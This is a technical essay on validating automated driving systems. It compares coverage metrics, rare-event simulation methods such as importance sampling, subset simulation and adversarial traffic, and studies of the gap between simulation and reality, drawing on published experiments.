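Some measures describe what the system did rather than the conditions around it. For behaviour coverage, a tester lists the behaviours a car must demonstrate, such as merging or yielding to a pedestrian, and calculates the percentage it has demonstrated. A car can score 100% by demonstrating each behaviour once, so the score doesn't measure how reliably it performs them.

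Asking for a behaviour in a simulation does not guarantee that it occurs. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, studied this in simulations built on world models, which are learned models that generate the surroundings as the test proceeds and react to the car. They separate the conditions requested from those that occurred, and both from the conditions for which there is valid evidence:

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence ÷ all requested conditions.

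Evidence is valid if it is plausible, is not a duplicate and does not result from a simulator fault. Of 360 requested simulations, 304 ran fully and 56 only in part. In one set of fifteen, the driving software under test never responded, so counting requests would have overstated how many tests it had undergone.

Other measures look inside the driving software. For software that decides by rules with adjustable parameters, a scenario covers a parameter if changing its value by a set amount changes the outcome of the simulation. At 100%, every parameter has made a difference at least once. For neural networks, the best-known measure is neuron coverage:

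neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in some test ÷ all neurons.

Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. A line of code that never runs is untested, but it's harder to say what behaviour is untested when a neuron stays inactive. Coverage reaches 100% once every neuron has been active at least once, even though the tests will have produced very few of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons in a network of 1,000. The SUNRISE review lists neuron coverage among the measures for which 100% is achievable. This seems optimistic, because some neurons may stay below the activation threshold for every realistic image.

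### The denominator problem

A coverage percentage depends on which scenario categories the analyst lists. The categories covered about 75% of the time in the HighD data. During the rest, either no other vehicle matched any category or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under test), would raise time coverage to 100%, although the recordings would be the same. With two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", an analyst could reach 100% without describing any interaction.

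Adding rare categories to the list describes the recorded driving more fully but tends to lower tag coverage, because few examples exist for the new categories. A developer who must report one number therefore has a reason to keep the list short. Alexander's second test doesn't prevent this, since the easiest way to make 100% achievable is to define fewer cells. A situation missing from the list, the term u in the failure-rate formula, doesn't affect the percentage.

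Using an outside list removes some of this freedom. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton et al., 2025) measures coverage against 95 types of conflict already defined in a large study of human driving, ranging from a loss of traction to a turn across another car's path. The developer can't shorten that list, but because it is based on human driving, it may well omit problems specific to machines, such as braking for a shadow.

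The numerator raises a similar question, because someone has to decide which conflicts a recording contains. Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro had people label a small sample. They used it to adapt a large vision-language model, which labelled more scenes, and then trained a small model to reproduce the labels from the driving system's own processed sensor data. This saves a great deal of computation, but anything the driving system fails to register could also be missing from the coverage record.

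Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said they continually add scenarios from road data and generators, but none reported an established method for deciding when they had enough.

### Why weights change the ranking

The basic measures treat all entries on a list alike. A tester can instead give each scenario type i a weight wᵢ:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

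where cᵢ is 1 if the suite includes the type and 0 if it does not. De Gelder and colleagues suggest exposure as a weighting factor in safety arguments, and recommend criticality as a guide to where testers should concentrate. In the following invented example, three suites divide six scenario types among them.

| Scenario type | Encounters per 10,000 | Criticality score | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
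| Following a car at steady speed | 9,000 | 1 | A |
| Approaching a slower car | 800 | 1 | A, B |
| Car cutting in | 150 | 2 | B |
| Merging into a busy lane | 40 | 2 | B |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind a bus | 9 | 10 | C |
| Driver on the wrong side of the road | 1 | 10 | C |

Each suite comes first under one of the three weightings:

| Weighting | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
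| None | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Exposure | 98% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Criticality | 8% | 19% | 77% |

The numbers measure different things. Exposure weighting gives the share of encounters on the road that belong to a tested type. It favours suite A, which contains almost nothing dangerous. Criticality weighting favours suite C, but a car could pass every test in that suite and still be unable to follow another car.

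Multiplying the two weights doesn't solve the problem. Suite A then scores 95%, because a ten-point criticality scale cannot offset a 9,000-fold difference in exposure. The right weight for estimating harm would be exposure times probability of failure times severity, but the probability of failure is what the tests are meant to measure.

Criticality scores also depend on the chosen measure. The review describes five families of measures, including those based on distance in time, the braking or steering needed to avoid a crash, and crash energy. A car at 120 km/h has nine times the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h, so an energy measure may rank a motorway scenario above the pedestrian and the bus, while time to collision ranks them in the opposite order. The review leaves how to balance exposure against criticality to future research.

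### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The most direct experiment is *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), in which Hawkins and Alexander planted seven faults in driving software and compared two test generators given the same computing time. The guided generator went through 20,000 candidate road maps and simulated only those that would fill an empty coverage cell. It reached about 80% situation coverage on average over five repetitions. The random generator simulated 218 maps on average and reached 36%.

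Coverage more than doubled, but Hawkins and Alexander found that the two methods detected faults about equally well, with a "very slight advantage" for situation coverage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, made a similar comparison at a simulated junction in varied environmental conditions and found that their version of situation coverage had no advantage over random generation.

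These results count against situation coverage as a predictor, but perhaps less than they seem to. A fault that appears on one map in a hundred has an 89% chance of appearing in a set of 218 random maps, so a guided generator could do little better. For a fault that appears on one map in a thousand, the chance is only 20%. Rare faults are the reason for measuring coverage, and if most of the planted faults were common, the experiments could not have revealed much difference between guided and random generation.

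Random behaviour can achieve high coverage without producing many useful tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre stretch of road, with five runs of 100 tests for each arrangement. It counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. Pedestrians who moved at random scored high on situation coverage, but with one pedestrian only 3.8% of the tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for a pedestrian trained by reinforcement learning. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8% for random movement and 40.2% for trained pedestrians.

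Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Franco-Vivo ended each test as soon as it became interesting, so the more effective pedestrians had less time to generate new situations. He also didn't record whether the car passed, so the study measures how often tests became challenging, not how many failures they found.

Cui and colleagues took 1,219 events from simulator logs and labelled 230 as genuine failures of the driving software, 299 as genuine dangerous events and 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the simulated map. They then compared rules for choosing 100 events, and repeated the comparison on a second pool that they built to resemble the output of a world model. Their own rule, WM-Cov, combines coverage with risk and realism and penalises artefacts and redundancy.

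| Selection rule | Coverage, first pool | Failures / artefacts | Coverage, second pool | Failures / artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 / 55 | 47% | 71 / 7 |
| Coverage only | 24% | 17 / 58 | 51% | 47 / 2 |
| Risk only | 9% | 100 / 0 | 41% | 61 / 25 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 / 0 | 49% | 76 / 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone was hardly better than choosing at random in the first pool, and in the second it found a third fewer failures. Choosing for risk alone found 100 failures in the first pool but had the lowest coverage, so the failures may have been repeats of the same few problems. The combined rule looks best, but the fact that it produced no artefacts is weak evidence, because the selection penalised events the researchers had already classed as artefacts. They also checked 141 of the labels and found exact agreement on only 41%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (1 is perfect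 agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They attribute this mainly to disputes over what counts as a duplicate, and the check confirmed the artefact labels.

The evidence on neuron coverage is more damaging. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their method takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until the networks disagree and previously inactive neurons become active. It exposed thousands of errors in networks trained on five data sets, including one for self-driving cars. But the search optimized for both disagreement and neuron coverage, so its success doesn't establish that test suites with higher neuron coverage find more errors.

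Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined that assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing algorithms for creating inputs that fool a network and added a term that increases neuron coverage. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' outputs were more biased towards particular classes. The experiment used neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, so in principle the measure could still be informative about a collection of ordinary road images. But a regulator who required a minimum neuron coverage would make it a target, and these results count against that use.

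### Coverage as a way of finding gaps

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this because they don't have to claim that a high score predicts safety. They argue that a low score or an empty cell shows where testing is missing. De Gelder and colleagues propose using their measures to decide which data to collect next and which categories to add, and they leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work.

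Mühlenstädt and Bause provide the clearest example. They represented traffic as graphs, in which each road user is a node and links record who follows, passes or faces whom. They then looked for 18 typical patterns in two sets of scenes. One contained 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from six US cities, and the other 2,050 scenes that they had generated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Overall node coverage was 62%, a figure that is hard to interpret by itself. The comparison between the two sets was far more informative:

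| Pattern | Share of real scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| One vehicle following another, no one else near | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The simulated traffic also lacked some common speeds within patterns it did contain. For example, vehicles in the neighbouring lane rarely travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second.

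Mühlenstädt and Bause did not test whether driving software fails more often in the missing patterns, but the gap could still hide failures. At a share of 0.3%, about six of the 2,050 simulated scenes show a vehicle pulling out at an intersection. If a car mishandled one in twenty such cases, six scenes would have about a 26% chance of revealing the problem. At the real share of 8.2%, there would be 168 such scenes, and the problem would almost certainly appear.

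The SUNRISE review warns that low coverage may reflect conditions that are unlikely or irrelevant in the ODD, so someone has to examine each gap and record either why it is acceptable or which tests will fill it. The comparison also misses any pattern that is absent from both the simulator and the recordings from six cities.

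## Simulation experiments that search for rare failures

If coverage scores are a poor guide to where a system fails, testers can search for failures directly. They may want to find failures for engineers to repair, or to estimate how often failures occur so that an assessor can compare the rate with a target. These aims are easy to confuse. A search that produces forty crashes overnight gives engineers plenty to repair, but it doesn't show whether the car would crash once in ten thousand miles or once in ten billion, because the search software steered the simulation towards crashes. An accurate failure rate may be of little help to an engineer if all the crashes behind it have the same cause.

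### Importance sampling

Take the car that passes a bus at night, and suppose it hits the emerging pedestrian in one encounter out of a million. A tester can estimate this probability p by simulating n encounters, drawn with the frequencies found on real roads, and counting the collisions. The relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is about

1 ÷ √(np).

A relative error of 10% requires np, the expected number of collisions, to be 100, which takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, one machine would need more than three years.

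Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The tester chooses a proposal distribution q, which draws rain, darkness and short time gaps more often than the natural distribution P does. Each simulated encounter x receives the weight w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x), so an encounter that q draws 1,000 times too often counts for one thousandth. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

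p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a collision.

This estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals p) as long as q can produce every encounter that could end in a collision.

Suppose that one run in ten ends in a collision under q, and that all of these runs have the same weight. The weight must then be 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, and the relative error is

√((1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × n)) = 3 ÷ √n.

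An error of 10% takes 900 runs. About 90 of them fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimated failure probability is 90 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 900, or one in a million, which is the correct value. This method reduces the number of runs by a factor of more than 100,000. In practice, the weights vary between failures, which increases the error and therefore the number of runs needed.

### When the proposal misses a failure

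Suppose the car also fails to see pedestrians in dark coats on wet asphalt, and the tester doesn't know this. This second weakness causes four collisions per million encounters, which brings the true rate to five per million. The proposal concentrates on short time gaps and draws a dark coat on wet asphalt only once in 100,000 runs.

In 900 runs, there is a 99% chance that this case never comes up. The tester then sees about 90 failures and reports a rate of one per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which is too low by a factor of five. The other 1% of the time, a single failure with a weight of 0.4 pushes the estimate to about 445 per million. The method is unbiased because the average over all repetitions is five per million, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low and looks precise.

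*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes how simulation can underestimate the failure probability of black-box systems, whose failure regions nobody knows in advance. Centring the proposal distribution on the most probable failure isn't enough to control the error. The resulting underestimate can be systematic, and the spread of the results may not reveal it.

One precaution is to draw some of the runs, say half, from the natural distribution. With half, no weight can exceed 2, which limits the damage from a bad proposal in the long run. This does little to find the missing failure, because a dark-coat case that the proposal never draws would still appear only once in about 500,000 runs.

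A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the shape of the failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes that the region is "orthogonally monotone", which means roughly that making a parameter more severe never turns a failure back into a pass. A neural network trained on a first batch of runs then helps construct upper and lower estimates that bracket the true failure probability. The assumption is reasonable for some parameters, such as fog thickness, but it fails for walking speed in the bus example, where a pedestrian can avoid the car by walking either slowly enough or fast enough.

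### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches the failure in stages, so the tester doesn't have to guess a proposal distribution in advance. It needs a score for how close each run came to a collision. Åsljung (2022) sets out the procedure in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology.

The tester simulates, for example, 1,000 encounters drawn from the natural distribution and keeps the 100 that came closest to a collision. Starting from these, the software makes small random changes to speeds and gaps. It accepts a change only if the new run is at least as close to a collision as the worst of the 100, and it chooses the changes so that natural frequencies still hold within this subset. Once there are again 1,000 encounters, the tester keeps the closest 100 and repeats the process until a good share of the runs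 are actual collisions. The failure probability is the product of the shares:

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

Six stages take 5,500 runs because each stage after the first reuses 100 earlier runs. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. In practice it is larger because each new encounter resembles the one it came from. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs for an error of 23%.

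Åsljung tested several closeness scores on a cruise control with emergency braking while simulated cars cut in ahead of it. All of them gave failure rates fairly close to the actual one, and scores related to the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable did slightly better. However, he chose the cruise control because it is simple and transparent, and a learned detector may fail more abruptly. If it detects a grey coat perfectly and a black one not at all, making the grey coat slightly darker brings the simulated runs no closer to a collision, so the score can't guide the search towards the failure. Åsljung warns that if a score stays at zero in a potentially dangerous case, the search can miss that case and the estimate can be biased.

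### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value extrapolation, one of the methods in Betschinske and colleagues' review, also needs a closeness score but works on recorded driving as well as in simulation. The analyst selects all moments at which the score exceeds a high threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them. According to this distribution, the chance that a near miss beyond u also exceeds a more extreme value x is

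(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If x is the value at which a crash happens, multiplying this chance by the frequency of near misses gives a crash rate, even if the recording contains no crash.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on ξ. Suppose a score of 1 means a crash, the threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.05. About 1 in a million near misses becomes a crash if ξ is −0.05, 45 in a million if ξ is 0 (where the formula becomes an exponential), and about 300 in a million if ξ is 0.05. An analyst with a few hundred near misses could hardly tell these three values of ξ apart.

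The choice of score matters more here than in subset simulation, which uses only the order of the runs. Åsljung compared the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a crash divided by the braking available, with measures such as time to collision. Two cars may both be two seconds from hitting the car ahead, one closing at 10 km/h and the other at 100 km/h. The second needs ten times as much braking (6.9 m/s² instead of 0.7 m/s²), so only it is in serious danger. In Åsljung's data, the brake threat number gave much more believable crash rates.

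He then checked the method against crash statistics, using 250,000 km of driving by humans. The estimates were credible, but two ways of fitting the curve led to different conclusions. When he used only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. He attributes this to their being trained test drivers, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact. The definition of a crash can also change the result. In simulated cut-ins, scoring based on the cars' predicted movements gave four times as many failures as scoring done afterwards from their actual movements.

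The rate this method yields is correct only if the fitted curve holds beyond the data. The method can't anticipate a failure that happens without a near miss first. Åsljung also proposes using it to monitor cars already in service, and in a simulated field test it stopped unsafe software much sooner than counting crashes did.

### Searching only for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail, without estimating the failure rate. At each time step of a driving simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as noise in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's pace. Its reward includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so less probable disturbances lower the reward more. If the run ends without a collision, the algorithm also receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car avoided one. Since a sum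 of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the highest reward goes to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. The probability of that sequence can be far below the failure rate. It might be one in a billion, while thousands of other sequences bring the total to one in a million.

In learned adversarial traffic, the same kind of algorithm drives the other cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated automated car on a three-lane motorway. Every tenth of a second, the network chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle. It received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

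With ordinary reinforcement learning, the network learned nothing because crashes were so rare that almost every run ended with zero points. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the 99.3% of time steps in the training data at which no crash was possible in the near future. The network then learned to cause crashes. This version of their work lists failures but does not give a failure rate.

Recent systems let testers adjust how aggressively the adversary vehicles drive. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes adversaries for intersections, lane changes and motorway merges in highway-env, a lightweight simulator. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes virtual and physical vehicles and raises the aggression whenever the car under test copes well. This is an efficient way to find a car's limits, but a good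 car then faces harder traffic than a bad one, so testers can't compare their crash counts. They also can't convert either count into crashes per mile unless the software records how probable each manoeuvre would have been on a real road.

### Adversarial traffic that still gives a rate

Feng's group at the University of Michigan has produced the best-known experiments that combine adversarial traffic with importance sampling. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) first built a model of ordinary traffic from recordings of motorway driving. It specifies how often drivers accelerated, braked or changed lanes in each traffic situation. Simulated traffic that follows these frequencies served as the baseline.

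In the accelerated test, the software multiplies the natural frequency of each possible manoeuvre by each nearby car by the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash. If the result for a car is high enough, the software draws that car's next manoeuvre partly from the natural frequencies and partly from these products. All other cars behave naturally. The software altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car under test.

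The alterations have to be sparse because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its manoeuvres. Suppose each altered manoeuvre has a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The error depends on the average squared weight, which grows by a factor of 1.25 with each alteration. After two alterations it is 1.56, and after a hundred it is about five billion.

Calculating the chance of a crash requires a guess about how the car under test will react. Feng and colleagues used two standard models of human driving as stand-ins for the car. One of their two test cars was built from these same models, so the guess suited it unusually well. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it the better check, and its estimated crash rate also agreed with the baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest that results from a car's earlier versions could improve the stand-in,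 which seems sensible, but traffic tuned to the old version may rarely trigger a failure introduced by an update.

In the 2023 work, a neural network learns how often the most dangerous nearby car should make its adversarial manoeuvre. The network's reward is based on the variance of the final estimate. This time, the team also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The table shows how many tests each experiment needed before the 90% confidence interval narrowed to plus or minus 30%. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

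| Experiment | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, motorway, rule-based car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, motorway, learned car | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
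| 2023, motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-ups are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 test of the learned car ten times under each of three settings, the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 in the table. On 500 processor cores, the natural-traffic test of the rule-based car took 19 hours and the accelerated one took about three minutes. Nineteen hours is already manageable, so the saving matters most when each run is slow, as on a test track.

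The evidence that the rates are unbiased is strongest for the short motorway test of 2023. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in adversarial traffic. The adversarial traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per test. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed, as did the distributions of impact speeds and near misses. Nobody can make the same check on a test track, because it would take over 20 million drives. With 156 tests, a type of failure that the adversarial traffic produces once in 1,000 runs has an 86% chance of not appearing.

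In the 2023 experiments, one variant produced a test environment that underestimated how often the car crashes. Its network learned from runs generated by its own current policy, and the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress. The variant that worked gathered its training data with a fixed policy. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they knew the correct crash rate from natural traffic. A tester who needs the accelerated method usually doesn't know that rate.

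"Unbiased" in these experiments means that the estimate agrees on average with the result from simulated natural traffic, not necessarily with results on real roads. The 2021 traffic model was based only on data from dry roads in daylight, and the 2023 work varied the traffic and road layout but not the weather.

### Scenarios written by generative models

Language models can turn a description of a hazard into a simulation, a job that otherwise takes a programmer. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) starts with a hazard analysis of the kind ISO 26262 requires. A fine-tuned language model receives a structured description of the road users, the weather, the triggering event and the parameter ranges, and writes code for the CARLA simulator. One of the paper's six scenarios is a child running into the road from between parked vehicles.

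Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% ran without syntax errors and 91.5% matched the description. Mismatches are more troublesome than syntax errors because a crash is obvious, while a program that simulates the wrong situation may pass for a completed test. Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100% coverage, but they count each parameter separately, and their roughly 1,000 runs can include only a small fraction of the grid's 15,120 combinations. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they identified as critical.

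The parameters come from chosen ranges without measured frequencies, so a crash in one of these scenarios can be listed as a failure but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The main benefit is that each test can be traced to a hazard that an engineer wrote down. This also limits the method as a search, because the hazard analysis has to come first.

A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, can generate new vehicle paths after training on recorded traffic. A guidance term can push those paths towards a collision while the model keeps them looking natural. To estimate the failure rate, a tester would need to know how much more often the guided model produces each path than real traffic does. That ratio is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so without further work this method also produces a list of failures but no rate.

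### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

Developers reasonably object that enough hostile drivers can make any car crash in an adversarial test. In one crash that Feng and colleagues' eight-car network found, a car on the right cut in, another moved over from the left, and a third accelerated from behind, boxing in the automated car. Real drivers almost never do this, and it isn't clear what any driver could have done to avoid the crash. Redesigning the car to survive such attacks might make it worse in ordinary traffic, for example by making it brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts.

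The simplest remedy is to limit what each adversary can do, but this is not enough. In the boxing-in crash, no car could brake harder than 4 m/s² or accelerate faster than 2 m/s², so each manoeuvre was ordinary, but the combination was strange. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* instead uses a difficulty factor to grade how adversarial the whole scene is, and reports results at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the other vehicles change speed smoothly and barely disturb the car under test. A crash at 0.2 is clearly more worrying than one at 0.8, but the scale doesn't measure how often either situation occurs.

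To exclude unavoidable crashes, a tester can run the same scenario with a model of a competent human driver and count only the crashes that this reference driver avoids. This defines "preventable", the term used in UN Regulation No. 157, but the result can depend on small differences in how the driver is modelled. In the bus example, a driver who brakes after one second stops 0.8 metres short of the pedestrian, while one who brakes after 1.2 seconds hits the pedestrian. An automated car that takes 1.2 seconds to brake therefore fails if the first driver is the reference, but not if the second is. Neither model accounts for the possibility that a careful person might slow down before passing the bus.

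A reference driver helps engineers decide which failures to repair. They shouldn't use it to remove crashes from a rate they will compare with human crash statistics, because those statistics include crashes that nobody could have avoided.

Exposure weights are the best answer to the objection that some simulated crashes are implausible, at least when the aim is to estimate a rate. The boxing-in crash can stay in the results because its weight is tiny. If its weight is 10⁻⁹ and an ordinary cut-in crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴, the boxing-in crash adds 100,000 times less to the estimate, so nobody has to decide whether it is realistic enough to count.

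However, the weights are only as accurate as the traffic model. In the 2021 model, all cars choose their manoeuvres independently, given their current positions and speeds, so three manoeuvres that each have a chance of one in 1,000 have a combined chance of one in a billion. If the three drivers are all swerving around a ladder that has fallen off a truck, and this happens in one such situation in 100,000, the combination is 10,000 times as common as its weight implies. Manoeuvres that never occur in the recordings have a natural frequency of zero, so the software treats them as impossible. If no one in the recordings drove on the wrong side of the road, wrong-way drivers add nothing to the estimated crash rate, however many tests the developer runs.

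## Studies that compare simulation with reality

Exposure weights correct for how often a simulated situation occurs on real roads, but not for errors in the simulation itself. If a simulated camera shows the pedestrian behind the bus more clearly than a real camera would, 300,000 clean runs show only that the car copes with simulated pedestrians.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways the gap between simulation and reality misleads testers. False confidence arises when the simulator is more benign than the road and hides real failures. False alarms occur when engineers investigate failures that the simulator itself caused. The review covered 235 studies of the gap and found that 76% proposed ways to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes,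 and even those don't establish which discrepancies turn a pass into a fail. False confidence is the greater danger for a minimum requirement because engineers rarely recheck passes.

### Which errors testers can measure directly

Vehicle physics is the easiest part of a simulation to check. Testers send the same steering, throttle and brake commands to a real car and a simulated one and compare their movements. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small model car and its digital twin, a simulated copy. The simulated car's braking distance was 12% too short. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns, possibly because it had been calibrated on right turns.

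Testers can also measure how accurately a simulator renders sensor data by placing a real and a virtual camera in the same position and comparing the images. Image similarity is only a proxy for whether the driving software reacts the same way to both, so testers have to run the software on them as well.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. Analysts can compare the average behaviour of simulated and recorded drivers, but a recording doesn't show what a pedestrian would have done if the car had braked earlier. To check how often a scenario occurs, analysts have to count encounters on the road, because repeating a test doesn't measure frequency.

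The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. In the bus example, a 12% error in braking distance would add about 1.4 metres to the real stopping distance, and the car would still stop almost five metres short of the pedestrian. If the real detector took 0.7 seconds longer than the simulated one, the car would travel nearly eight metres further and hit the pedestrian.

### Paired tests with small cars

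In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had three neural networks steer a 1:16 scale car around an 11-metre indoor track, and repeated every test in simulation. In 285 paired tests, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog. In another 36, they added adversarial patterns, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. They graded each failure by how badly and how early the car left the track. The simulated and real grades matched in 58% of the tests with corrupted images and 56% of the adversarial ones.

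With corrupted images, the simulated car failed 197 times (69%) and the real car 206 times (72%). A developer who compared only these totals could miss how often the results differed on individual tests. In a breakdown of 86 simulated passes, the real car failed 25 of the matching tests (29%). Combining the published tables gives roughly 85% agreement on pass or fail. This is higher than 58% because it counts two failures of different severity as agreement.

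With the adversarial patterns, by contrast, the simulated car failed more often than the real one, in 32 of 36 tests compared with 22. A simulator can therefore underestimate one hazard and overestimate another, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

Something other than the simulator may have caused some of the disagreement. Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and physical cars ran different versions of it. They also added the corruptions digitally in both settings, so the physical car never drove through real fog.

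Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem by using the same driving software throughout. They compared a real car on a real course with three substitutes: a full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, and "mixed reality", in which software inserted virtual obstacles into the data from a real car's sensors. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network that turned camera images into steering commands, and the other had separate modules for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor and for planning routes. The table gives failures out of total runs.

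| System and course | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Single network, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | – | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

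Full simulation gave the right failure count in three of the six rows, false alarms in one, and false confidence in two. Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six, although with so few runs, matching a count of 4/8 exactly is partly luck.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its detector and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The real car's earlier failures had come from perception, and the simulated sensor data were too clean to cause them. The physics errors were large in percentage terms, but they mattered less here than the sensor errors.

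### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, both on a test track in California and in a simulated copy of it. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario. In about 2% of them, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which they classed as unsafe. They then made 23 runs of seven versions on the track, using a pedestrian dummy.

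Two of the seven versions had been unsafe in simulation. On the track, five of their eight runs were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The other five versions had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs were safe on the track. Overall, the simulation and track results agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%.

The distances agreed less well. One version had a closest approach of 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. Another had a closest approach of 4.78 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this spread arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the timings from the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by about a metre on average, several times the difference between repeated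 simulations. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

Fifteen runs also provide very little information about rare failures. One of the fifteen was unsafe, so the share of simulated passes that would be unsafe on the track could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. A tester using only paired tests would need 300,000 track runs without a failure, all of scenarios the car had passed in simulation, to show that simulated passes meet the bus example's limit of 1 in 100,000. Fremont's team of about eight people did around 25 runs a day, so 300,000 runs would take them about 12,000 days.

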